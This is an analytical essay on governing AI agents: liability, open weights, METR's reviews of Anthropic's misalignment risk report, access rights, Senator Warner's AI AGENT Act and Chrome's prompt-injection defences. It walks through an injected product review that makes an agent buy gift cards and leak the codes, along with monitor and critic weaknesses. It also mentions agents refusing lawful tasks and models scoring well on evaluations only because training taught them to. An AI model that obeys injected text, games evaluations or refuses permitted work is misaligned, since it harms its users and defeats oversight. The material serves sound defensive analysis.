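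US law may soon change. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes a proposed federal law, the Secure AI Development Act, that would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment. Congress could also override state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises a leaked draft federal bill from Anthropic, partly because it would have displaced so much state law.

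### When anyone can download the model

A developer can't cut off people who misuse a downloaded copy of its model, and it may never find out that they have trained the copy to stop refusing harmful requests. If the developer later discovers that the model readily sends gift-card codes to strangers, it can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

This makes testing before release more important, because the developer can decide only once whether to release the weights. But a developer who meets a duty at that stage still can't control what others do to the model afterwards. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less. For open-weight models, a check in the browser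 or at the bank may be the only protection left for the people an outsider targets.

### How far to trust a developer's assurances

A duty on developers also works only if someone can tell whether they have met it. Anthropic's August 2026 report dealt at length with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known faults would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive unknown faults were very unlikely. It also expected its safeguards to stop much of the harm from any that remained.

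In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. That reason will become less reassuring with each stronger model. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

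The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. METR had much more access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined another danger, AI that automates AI research. METR again judged the risk of catastrophe low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

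A developer can also be mistaken about its own records. Anthropic's first search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. While gathering material for an outside review by METR, the company came across transcripts that the search had missed, and only then discovered a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. No browser maker could have carried out that search, but Anthropic found the missing transcripts only because of the outside review.

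More auditing won't be enough if auditors don't know what to measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether more powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. Good scores may only mean that training taught a model to do well on the test. The evidence on everyday mistakes is much better, because a developer can run thousands of practice purchases and an outsider can repeat them. A regulator could reasonably hold a developer to a maximum rate of wrong orders today, but would have much more trouble setting a pass mark for the rare, severe failures that these statutes are mainly about.

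## The case for limiting what companies may block

A company with a duty to prevent harm has a reason to block agents, but it may also block them out of self-interest. A browser maker could shut out a rival's shopping agent and call it a security measure. A model developer could train its agent to refuse a lawful purchase because refusing is safer for the developer. The third position in this debate is that someone who may use a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent to use it, and that no company should decide alone which agents may act.

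In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue for limiting what companies may block, focusing mainly on destination sites such as shops and social networks, which can already keep agents out. Amazon and WhatsApp restrict automated access in their terms of service, and an executive at X has threatened to ban users who experiment with it. US computer-crime law can back up a site's technical barriers, and a preliminary ruling in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity suggests that an agent may need the shop's permission as well as the user's. Sites developed most of these defences against scrapers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk, usually for their operators' profit. Pattison and colleagues argue that a user's agent is different because it can keep to things the user could have done by hand.

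### Delegation, transparency and proportional restriction

Under their delegation principle, anyone entitled to use a service may normally do so through an authenticated agent, and a site needs a good reason to block that agent. The user in the ink example has an account with the shop and may buy a cartridge there, so the agent may too. The agent gains no rights of its own, so the principle does not protect it if it buys a $60 cartridge or a monthly subscription when the user's instruction was to buy ink for at most $40. It also does not protect an agent that copies the shop's catalogue to help train its developer's next model.

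A shop might argue that because it can stop customers from lending their accounts to friends, it should also be able to stop them from lending accounts to software. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend might otherwise have paid for an account, whereas the agent was never going to be a customer. They compare the agent to a browser, which a shop can't choose for its visitors. The comparison works well for an agent that only follows instructions, but it is weaker if the agent's provider earns commission from a stationery chain, because a third party then profits from the user's access.

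The transparency principle applies to both sides. The shop would have to publish what it lets agents do, what it blocks and why. It could not secretly slow an agent down, because the user might blame the agent and switch to the shop's own. The agent would have to identify itself and the person it acts for. Pattison and colleagues suggest that an agent looking at ink prices, which anyone can see without logging in, could prove that somebody had authorised it without naming that person. Even so, the duty would change current practice a great deal, because most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied gave websites no stable details to check.

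Under the principle of proportional restriction, a site may block agents only if there is evidence of a concrete risk, either from real incidents or from tests that show how the harm would happen. The site can therefore act before anyone is harmed. The restriction must also pass a three-part test used in constitutional law: it must suit its aim, no milder measure would achieve the same aim, and its burdens must not outweigh its benefits.

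Suppose agents place 10,000 honest orders a month at the ink shop, and hijacked agents also buy 20 gift cards worth $200 each. A ban on all agents would prevent $4,000 of losses, but if each honest order saves its user a dollar's worth of time, it would also cost users $10,000. The shop could instead text the account holder for approval whenever an agent tries to buy a gift card. If that stopped 18 of the 20 purchases, it would prevent $3,600 of losses, and if it caused 300 honest gift-card buyers 50 cents' worth of trouble each, it would cost them $150. The shop could argue that the text message doesn't fully achieve the same aim because it misses two purchases, but the ban would still fail the third part of the test.

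Under this principle, fraud, server load, safety and other people's privacy can justify a restriction, but keeping customers locked in or protecting the shop's own agent from competition cannot. Pattison and colleagues also doubt that lost advertising revenue should count as a reason, because the law already lets people use ad blockers.

### What the objectors say

Agents can be expensive for websites to serve. Site operators have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person, though the paper doesn't identify the operators. The proportionality principle would let a site limit agents to control such costs. Most AI traffic comes from scrapers that collect training data, and the principles would not protect them. According to Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, those scrapers produced up to 32 times as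 much traffic as users' agents in 2025. Scrapers could pose as users' agents to get in. Pattison and colleagues rely on identification to prevent this, so their scheme needs credentials that are hard to forge.

Publishers that depend on advertising have a harder problem, since an agent can fetch an article without anyone seeing an advertisement. Pattison and colleagues expect licensing deals and small per-page payments from agents to replace some of the lost income, but they admit that they have no complete economic plan. They also accept that AI systems often use articles without crediting the publisher, but they treat this as a separate problem that exists with or without a right of access.

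Amazon and X also argue that they own their infrastructure and may decide who uses it. US competition law gives them considerable support. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to help their competitors. Pattison and colleagues want legislators to change the law, so the precedent doesn't defeat their proposal. They point out that the law has long protected the screen readers blind people use, even though these also come between a site and its visitor.

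The proportionality principle can be hard to apply, as a case from Wikipedia shows. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Claude, began editing articles and writing new ones. Volunteers noticed, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues think the ban fits their principles, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who check edits. But they describe this agent as relatively well behaved, so the case for banning it rested largely on what many others might do. They reject similar speculative reasoning when a shop uses it. They make an exception for places meant for humans, such as support groups, and Wikipedia might be one.

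Pattison and colleagues accept that wider access would give attackers more opportunities for fraud and prompt injection. They reply that they defend only agents that stay within their users' instructions, carry authenticated credentials and owe duties to their users. That is a weak answer to hijacking. An agent that buys a $200 gift card because of a line in a product review still has valid credentials at checkout, so the shop can confirm who sent it but can't tell whose instructions it is following.

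Another objection is that richer users might get better deals, because early experiments suggest that weaker agents lose out when they negotiate with stronger ones. Pattison and colleagues leave open whether this would be worse than the power that large sites already have over their users. Other critics think the proposal is too modest, because business-software companies have begun to block agents from customers' own data. Pattison and colleagues would extend the same principles to those companies.

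### Agents that work for their users

A right to send an agent helps users only if they can get one that acts in their interests. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) distinguish two ways agents could develop. A "platform agent" serves the company that controls it, which might be Google or Amazon, or a newer company such as OpenAI that wants a similar position. An "agent advocate" represents only its user, as a lawyer represents a client. It could run on the user's computer or in an encrypted private cloud.

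A platform agent looking for ink could favour its owner's brand, or a seller that shares revenue with its owner. It would also learn a lot about the user over the years, and the user would lose the benefit of that knowledge by switching to a rival. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to become the norm unless somebody intervenes, because the large companies already have the users and the data, and have invested billions in AI models.

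They also object to leaving the decision to developers, because the training that stops a model from helping criminals can also make it enforce the company's own rules, legitimate or not. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents that refuse to break the law, but similar training could produce an agent that refuses to cancel a user's subscription to the company's service.

Kapoor and colleagues propose broad public access to computing power and to capable models that the platform companies don't own. They also want open standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation to stop those companies from shutting out competitors. Independent models would make it easier for users to leave an agent that isn't loyal to them, but harder to stop users who misuse agents. If a thief runs an agent on his own computer to try a list of stolen cards, no provider can close his account. The proposed safety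 standards would have to deal with this, because a loyal agent would be more useful to the thief.

### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could already act against a site that promises open access but secretly blocks agents, because that may deceive customers. They doubt that the FTC could create a general right of access without legislation from Congress, since courts have recently struck down several of its major rules.

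Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced a bill of this kind, the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), on 21 July 2026. Its official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), lists no other sponsor and shows that the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending there. The firm's account of the introduced bill matches the main features of the June discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). The thresholds and deadlines below come from that draft, in which at least one number was still in brackets.

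The draft covers any consumer-facing online service with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Its examples are shopping, social media, personal finance and AI services. A giant retailer would have to admit agents, and a large chatbot service would have to admit other companies' agents, but a small stationery shop could still refuse all agents. An app store might count as a retailer, while a card network probably falls outside the definition because it deals mainly with banks. Browsers are harder to classify. The draft therefore applies much more clearly to large destination sites than to the platforms an agent passes through to reach them.

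A covered site would have to provide an interface through which an agent could shop, post or change account settings on the same terms as its user. The site could charge for heavy use, but only in proportion to its costs and risks. If the site had its own agent, it would have to offer competing agents an equivalent connection. It could not redesign the interface to shut them out. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill as introduced treats this interface as a separate "door" for agents and does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and shops as if it were the user. Many agents on the market work that way.

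In return, an agent would owe its user duties like those of a lawyer or trustee. Under the June draft, it could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm or depart from the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with ordinary care and keep a record of its actions for the user. Its provider could not use the purchase history for advertising, and no terms of service could waive any of these duties. A provider that took a commission for steering its users towards more expensive ink would therefore break the law, even if its terms disclosed the arrangement. A large site's own agent would owe the same duties.

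Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents used the interface. The FTC could let them register by declaring that they complied, and would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration or leave that to an approved certification body. The draft doesn't clearly require providers to wait for the evaluation before getting access, so a badly made agent might shop for months before anyone evaluated it. People who run an agent only for themselves also count as providers and would have to register like a company. This requirement fits poorly with Kapoor and colleagues' idea of an agent that runs on each person's own computer and acts as their advocate.

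Independent bodies could certify agents against published standards and reassess them periodically. A certified agent would be presumed to have complied with its duties, though the FTC could rebut that presumption. No certifier would be allowed to get most of its revenue from a single agent provider or large site. But it could still get all of its revenue from several dozen providers, each of which might prefer a lenient certifier.

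The draft lets a covered site refuse an agent on specific grounds: the provider has not registered, the user has withdrawn consent, the agent "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity", or the agent fails the site's own security standards, which the site must file with the FTC for publication. The site must tell the provider why, report the refusal to the FTC and allow 14 days for a fix, during which it may keep the agent out. The provider can appeal, and the FTC may restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported by the site's evidence.

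### Whether anyone can check an agent's loyalty

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, likes the bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet enforce them. Writing about the June draft in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026), she points out that a useful record would show why an agent acted as well as what it did. Current models cannot provide a reliable explanation. When several agents deal with one another, it may be impossible to trace a bad result to any of them.

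Loyalty is also hard to define. A shopper may care about price, quality, ethics and status, and may not have told the agent how to weigh them. If the agent buys $39 ink when another shop has it for $33, it may have guessed the user wanted faster delivery, or favoured a shop that pays the agent's provider. Goodman warns that honest mistakes and self-dealing may be hard to tell apart. The FTC could still compare thousands of purchases and check whether an agent chose the paying shop unusually often. The draft makes providers answerable for a pattern of violations, and such a comparison is better evidence of a pattern than a single bad purchase is.

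Her political objection may be harder to fix. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss commissioners of independent agencies, so the FTC has less protection from political pressure. Under the draft, the FTC could cancel a provider's registration and so shut it out of every large site's agent interface at once. No shop has comparable power over an agent today. Goodman also notes that the bill is a consumer-protection measure, so large services could still favour some communications over others. Her precedent for forced access is the EU's Digital Markets Act, whose interoperability rules have proved difficult to enforce.

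Goodman doesn't think these gaps are fatal, because governments with enough staff and authority can push industry to develop the missing auditing methods and standards. Until those exist, the FTC would be enforcing a duty of loyalty that it could often check only from the outside.

### Shared identity and certification systems

Some of this work could move to systems that no single shop or AI company controls. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared protocols and technical systems that sit outside the agents. It compares them with HTTPS, which lets a browser check which website it has reached and encrypts the connection. Some would link an agent's actions to a person or company. Others would shape how agents deal with websites and with one another, or detect harmful actions and help to undo them.

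In the ink purchase, the agent would give the shop proof of who was responsible for it and a certificate from an outside body describing how it had behaved in tests. The shop would admit any agent with the right credentials, so it would not need its own list of favoured providers. If the agent then bought a gift card on a stranger's instructions, the shop could warn other shops through a shared reporting system and might be able to cancel the card before the stranger spent it.

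Warner's draft of the AI AGENT Act would provide part of this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, would identify or develop protocols for credentials that state what a user has authorised and that the user can cancel in real time. A credential could include the $40 limit, which the shop does not currently receive. But a shop that knew the limit might raise its price to $39.99, so it may be safer to send the limit to the bank instead.

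A certificate also describes only the agent as tested. The provider may replace the model a week later, and even an unchanged agent may meet an attack that the tests did not include. Someone must also decide which certifiers to trust. Browser makers decide which issuers of website certificates to accept, so even HTTPS depends on their discretion. A public system for agents would need an authority that could say no to Google and OpenAI, which would raise Goodman's question about who controls that authority.

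### Who would stop a harmful agent

| Scheme | Who could stop the agent | On what grounds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three principles | The destination site | Evidence of a concrete risk, with no milder measure that would work | Nobody yet has the job of judging disputes |
| Agents loyal to users | The user, by switching the agent off | The user's own decision | Users who want the agent to do harm |
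| AI AGENT Act, June draft | A large site, for its own service; the FTC, for the agent interfaces of all large sites | No registration, withdrawn consent, repeated fraud, or a breach of security standards or the agent's duties | Agents that use an ordinary browser |
| Shared infrastructure | Whoever issues or checks credentials | False, expired or cancelled credentials | Hijacked agents with valid credentials |

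Suppose a researcher shows that one line in a product review can make a popular agent buy gift cards. Under the June draft, a large shop with suitable security standards could block that agent the same day, without waiting for "repeated" fraud, and the agent would stay blocked until its provider fixed the fault. Every other large site would have to decide for itself whether to block the agent unless the FTC cancelled the provider's registration, and the draft sets no deadline for doing so. Cancellation would also affect only registered providers.

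The fines might make shops hesitate to block agents, because the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation. A shop that wrongly blocked an agent with 100,000 users could face 100,000 violations. Shops would also have to set reasonable security standards, but the draft bill attaches no similar penalty to each fraudulent order that gets through. This could give shops a reason to block too little, the opposite of the incentive for a browser maker that is liable only for hijackings.

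A thief with stolen cards would not register. He could send an agent through an ordinary browser, where the shop might take it for a person, and the bank would again be the company best placed to notice the failed payments. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not ask for access either. Admission rules can require honest agents to identify themselves, which may make the others easier to spot, but someone still has to look for them.

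The user's main protection against an agent's mistakes is the power to withdraw consent, which users usually exercise only after a mistake, such as the delivery of the wrong cartridge. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the introduced bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions, whether through its own error or because of prompt injection. It gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that results in a booking that costs much more than the user expected. The June draft gives users a way to complain to the FTC but no new right to sue. It would also create a working group of government agencies to develop proposals on fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes involving agents, but only where these harm businesses or the government.

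## Browsers as security enforcers

Browser makers have restrained strangers' code for about thirty years, mostly without a law requiring it. Almost every web page runs a small program from a company the user may never have heard of, and people open dozens of pages a day with little harm. The AI AGENT Act would mostly exclude agents that use an ordinary browser, so it matters whether browser makers could restrain those agents too.

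### Keeping two websites apart

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) explains the same-origin policy with two sites, bank.com and attacker.com. Suppose a user has both open in separate tabs and has logged in to the bank. The browser stores a cookie, a short piece of text that identifies the user to the bank with every request. Code on the attacker's page could try to read the account balance, but the browser prevents this by enforcing the same-origin policy, which lets a script read another page's content only if both pages have the same origin. The policy applies even if attacker.com embeds the bank's page in a frame.

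A browser decides whether two pages have the same origin by comparing their scheme, host and port, so it doesn't need to know what either page is about or what its owner wants. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an unencrypted page on www.example.com. A second page in the same folder has the same origin. The encrypted version of the first page has a different origin because its scheme is https instead of http. Dropping the "www" or using port 8080 also makes the origin different, because it changes the host or the port. The policy restricts only what software does by itself, so users can still copy a number from one page and paste it into another.

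The policy proved hard to enforce. Chrome used to run pages from different sites in the same process, so their data shared the same memory. An attacker who exploited a bug in the code that displays pages could read any of that data. Google was already working on giving each site its own process, a design called Site Isolation, when researchers published the Spectre attack in January 2018. Spectre exploits the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed, and it could let a script read its own process's memory even without a browser bug. By July 2018, Google had turned on Site Isolation for 99% of Chrome's desktop users, which increased memory use by 10–13%.

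Google builds Chrome on Chromium, an open-source project that many other browsers use. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that an attacker has already taken over the process that displays a page, and describes what that process should still be unable to read. On desktop computers, Chromium aims to isolate all sites from one another, while on Android it isolates sites where the user has entered a password. Chromium's *Web Platform Security Guidelines* rule out any setting that would let a company's IT department bypass the same-origin policy.

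### Disciplining other companies

Browser makers have also forced other companies to change. An encrypted website needs a certificate, a signed statement that links its domain to an encryption key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these, and each browser has a list of the authorities it trusts. If a browser maker removes an authority from the list, visitors to sites that use that authority's certificates see a full-page warning.

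| Authority | What went wrong | What browser makers did | What happened to the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | In 2011 an intruder issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains | Google, Mozilla and Microsoft withdrew trust within days of the discovery in late August | DigiNotar went bankrupt in September 2011 |
| Symantec | In March 2017 Google said that Symantec had failed to supervise the issuing of at least 30,000 certificates; Symantec disputed the number | Chrome rejected older certificates from April 2018 and nearly all the others from October 2018 | Symantec sold the business to DigiCert in 2017 |
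| Entrust | It repeatedly broke industry rules and failed to keep promises to improve | Chrome stopped trusting certificates issued after 11 November 2024, and Mozilla soon did the same | Entrust sold the business to Sectigo in 2025 |

The DigiNotar case did the most harm. Investigators found that users at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had received the false Google certificate, which could have let someone read their email. An Iranian user exposed the break-in after Chrome, which had a built-in list of the certificate authorities Google used, displayed a warning. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks earlier but had not disclosed it.

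Withdrawing trust is a powerful penalty because an authority can't sell certificates that browsers reject. But it also hurts the websites that already use the authority's certificates. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, while Symantec, whose customers included a large share of the web's busiest sites, got 19 months from Google's first proposal to the final cut-off. A browser maker that wanted to cut off an agent with 100 million users would face the same problem. The threat of losing trust can also be enough to change how authorities work. Google has pushed them to stop using outdated registration records, phone calls and emails to check who controls a domain.

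Google labeled unencrypted websites before it used warnings that block the page. In January 2017, Chrome began marking unencrypted pages as "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. It extended the label that October to any unencrypted page where the user typed something, and in July 2018 to all unencrypted pages. According to Google, the share of desktop page visits that went to unencrypted password or card forms fell by 23% within about three months of the first step. Between autumn 2016 and autumn 2017, the encrypted share of Chrome's traffic on Android rose from 42% to 64%, and the number of top 100 websites using encryption by default rose from 37 to 71.

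The label wasn't the only cause of this, because the non-profit Let's Encrypt had begun giving away certificates at the end of 2015. The 23% fall is better evidence of the label's effect, since it covers exactly the pages that Chrome had started to label. Encryption also doesn't stop a site from defrauding its visitors. A fake Walmart store can get a valid certificate, and Google dropped Chrome's padlock icon in 2023 partly because people took it as a sign that a site was trustworthy.

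### When a security rule also limits ad blockers

The most disputed case concerns extensions, small programs that users add to a browser. Under Chrome's old rules, an ad blocker could inspect every request a page made and decide with its own code whether to block it. A malicious extension could use the same power to spy on the user. Under Manifest V3, the new rules Google proposed in late 2018, an ad blocker gives Chrome a list of filtering rules in advance, and Chrome does the blocking. Google began to phase out extensions built for the old rules in June 2024, and by the summer of 2025 ordinary users could no longer run the original version of uBlock Origin, a popular ad blocker.

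Google had a security reason for the change. In 2019 it said that 42% of the malicious extensions it had found since the start of 2018 used the old request interface. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that extensions can still watch requests under the new rules, so the change removes flexible blocking but leaves extensions much of their ability to spy. Google also earns most of its money from advertising. Mozilla kept the old blocking interface in Firefox, which suggests that a browser maker could make extensions more secure without removing that interface.

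The damage to ad blocking seems to have been smaller than critics feared. Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos of Goethe University Frankfurt compared old and new versions of several ad blockers in 2025 and found no statistically significant loss of effectiveness. They tested the filters that ad blockers use today, so their result doesn't show how well the new versions will cope if advertisers change their methods. Ad blocker developers now depend on Google to add any new kind of filtering rule they need. An agent provider would depend on Google in a similar way if Chrome controlled which actions its agent could take.

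### The ink purchase under Chrome's agent controls

Much of this protection assumes that a person is present, and an agent breaks that assumption. Iqbal notes that browsers rely on it when they block pop-ups until somebody clicks, ask before a site uses the camera, and show the site's origin in the address bar. An agent can also read both the bank's page and the attacker's page and carry text from one to the other, which a script cannot do.

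*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), published in December 2025, describes how Google protects Chrome's own agent. Parker accepts that the planner, the Gemini model that chooses each step, is inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. Google trains the planner to resist known attacks and adds several controls in case that fails. Suppose a user asks this agent to order ink for under $40, and the shop's page includes the review with the hidden gift-card instruction.

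The planner first proposes which sites to use. A gating function, which doesn't receive any untrusted page content, then checks whether each origin is relevant to the task and puts the relevant ones in either a read-only or a read-writable set. The printer maker's support site could be read-only, so the agent could look up the cartridge number but not click or type. The shop would be read-writable. A frame from an advertising company would be in neither set, so Chrome would leave it out of what the planner receives. This control works against Google's interest in advertising, unlike the limits on ad blockers.

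The origin sets don't stop the hostile review, because it comes from the shop's own origin. A separate classifier checks each page for text aimed at AI models and blocks actions based on anything it flags. Parker admits that the classifier cannot catch everything. If it misses the review, the planner may try to add the gift card to the basket.

Before the click, a second Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic compares the proposed action with the user's goal. Google based it partly on an earlier research design called CaMeL. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so instructions in the review can't reach it directly. The user wanted ink, so the critic should veto the gift card purchase. The planner then uses the feedback to make a new plan and can return control to the user if it keeps failing.

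A $60 cartridge is a harder case because the critic can object only if the metadata includes the price, and Parker does not list what the metadata contains. More detail would help the critic judge purchases, but sellers write the names and descriptions of their products, so each extra field could carry an attacker's text to the critic.

If the critic also fails and the agent buys the gift card, the outsider still needs the code. The planner could send it by opening an address on the outsider's site that contains the code, since a site's owner can see which addresses visitors request. Chrome has a fixed check against this, which allows an address written by the model only if it is known and public. The outsider's site would also have to pass the gating function. But the shop's site is an approved origin where the agent may type, so only the classifier, the critic or the user could stop it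 from posting the code there in a public reply to the review.

Chrome asks the user for permission before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banking and medical sites, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model never receives directly. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or have the user take the last step. A user who reads the checkout page will notice a $200 gift card, but research on permission prompts suggests that many people approve without reading.

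Unlike the full design, the first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it limited where the agent could click and type but had no separate limit on what it could read. Parker explains that Google wanted to see how the controls affected real tasks before tuning them, and calls the security of web agents an emerging field.

### What changed in 2026

Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January, as Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported. PPC Land's *Chrome auto browse lets AI agents book travel and fill forms alone* notes that only paying subscribers in the United States could use it at first, and that Google published no measurements from its tests. By October it had reached subscribers in India, on Android phones as well as computers, according to Kanchwala, in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let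 It?*

The controls changed less visibly. In April, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that the team was tuning them based on real use and had built more sets of test attacks. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described the same main layers to business customers. Chrome's history now marks pages that the agent opened in the background, and an employer's rules on confidential data can apply to agents as they do to staff. Berschadski also writes that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action, which is a firmer description of confirmations than Parker's. Neither Bawa nor Berschadski reports how often attacks succeed.

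Chromium's published code combines fixed rules with judgement when an agent moves to a new address. The agent may continue if the origin is unchanged or the address is on a fixed allowlist. If the address is on a block list, Chromium stops the agent without asking the user. For sensitive sites, a setting determines whether the browser asks the user or refuses. For origins the agent hasn't used before, comments in the code describe either asking the user or calling a server. Parker's account suggests that a version of the critic makes the judgement when Chrome doesn't ask the user.

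Researchers and Google itself found several ways around or through the controls during the year:

- In June, according to Montti (2026), in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, Chrome's guidance warned that attackers could manipulate agents through WebMCP, a way for websites to offer tools directly to agents.
- In July, Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) listed a high-severity flaw in Actor, the part of Chrome that carries out an agent's actions. Actor had not checked untrusted input thoroughly enough.
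- In August, the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated an attack that Callahan says hijacked five browser agents, including Gemini, when they visited a compromised page.
- In September, Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reported that a malicious extension could manipulate agents in Chrome and several other browsers. Checking web pages for hostile text would not remove that danger.

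These findings show that attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against ordinary users. Google can also repair Chrome quickly. *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google used AI to find security bugs and fixed more of them in two releases than in the previous 23 combined. However, bugs in code are easier to fix permanently than a model's tendency to treat what it reads as trustworthy.

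The next change may be stricter. On 24 November, Europa Press' *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) reported that Google was working on a permission system for agents. Qué!'s *Google le pone correa a los agentes IA de Chrome* (2026) describes restricted sessions in which agents would need authorisation before they navigated, clicked or ran scripts. The system is still a proposal, but if it covered Google's rivals' agents, Chrome would be enforcing safety on them as well as on Google's own agent.

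### How other browsers compare

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. In most of them, the browser's maker had built in the agent. They built test websites on separate origins and asked each agent to read and fill in pages. In one test, the user told the agent to follow any instructions on the page, a much cruder method than a real prompt injection.

| Agent | Reads a frame from another origin | Types into a page when the user asks | Types what the page instructs in the crude test |
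|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, since late January 2026 | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

They completed an attack on Atlas in which a page used the agent to steal data from a different origin. For Chrome, Claude and Comet, they found the conditions for the same attack but no working injection. Chrome's agent read frames from other origins, which fits Parker's statement that the first version didn't track what the agent could read. The safest agents in the table were also the least useful, because they could hardly act. Firefox's agent, for instance, could not have ordered the ink.

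Unlike the other agents tested, Claude for Chrome is an extension, with permission to work on every site. It could run its own code inside pages, including in frames from other origins. Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against using it. Chrome therefore gave another company's agent broader powers over web pages than any other agent in the test had, even though Google had designed detailed limits for its own agent. Chrome has a record of restraining outsiders, but it has not yet restrained their agents in the same way.

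OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full prompt-injection attack, while Google, Microsoft and Brave responded in detail. Roesner told the University of Washington that companies are releasing these browsers under competitive pressure. A duty that applied to every browser maker would put cautious companies at less of a disadvantage.

### Why a fixed rule is not enough

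The same-origin policy is reliable partly because the browser only has to check whether two origins match, and the wording of a page can't change the result. Chrome's agent controls also depend on judgements, such as whether a stationery shop is relevant to a request for ink or whether a gift card serves the user's goal. Google uses a model to make these judgements, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how the model judges relevance or how well that judgement withstands malicious input.

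Several researchers have tried to keep the rule fixed. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes keeping a list of every origin that an agent has read in a conversation. The agent could send requests anywhere while the list was empty. Once it had read one origin, it could contact only that origin, and after two or more it could contact none, because nobody could tell which page had influenced it. This would stop the outsider from collecting the gift-card code on another site. But an agent that had looked up the cartridge number on the printer maker's site could not then open the shop to buy the ink.

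SOPGuard, a system by Wang and colleagues, is more permissive. It labels everything the agent reads with its origin and keeps the label when the agent summarises or rewrites it. If the agent tries to enter labelled data on a page with another origin, the browser stops and asks the user. In an open-source agentic browser, SOPGuard removed every violation in the team's own benchmark and added 2–6% to running times. It also caught unintended leaks. When users asked the browser to summarise a page containing a frame from another site and enter the summary on that page, the browser copied the other site's data every time.

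During the ink purchase, SOPGuard would ask the user before the agent typed either the printer maker's cartridge number or a bank balance into the shop's search box. The origin labels don't show that the first is harmless and the second is private. SOPGuard would allow the gift card purchase, because the review and the purchase are both on the shop's site.

A third approach has a model choose the rules and the browser enforce them. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) uses a model to select the narrowest suitable permissions for the user's task, and the browser checks each request against them. For the ink order, these might allow a search and one purchase but no gift cards. Meng, Feng and colleagues found that current models choose the permissions accurately. But somebody has to describe what each site's requests do and write policies for them, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that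 this puts a burden on web developers.

Chrome's critic needs no such help from the shop, but Google built both the critic and the planner it checks with Gemini. Keeping page content away from the critic protects it from an attacker's wording, but not from mistakes that both models tend to make, such as misunderstanding which cartridge the user wants. Suppose attackers fool the planner in 10 of every 100 attempts. If the critic missed a tenth of those bad actions, one attempt would succeed. If it made many of the same mistakes as the planner and missed half, five would succeed.

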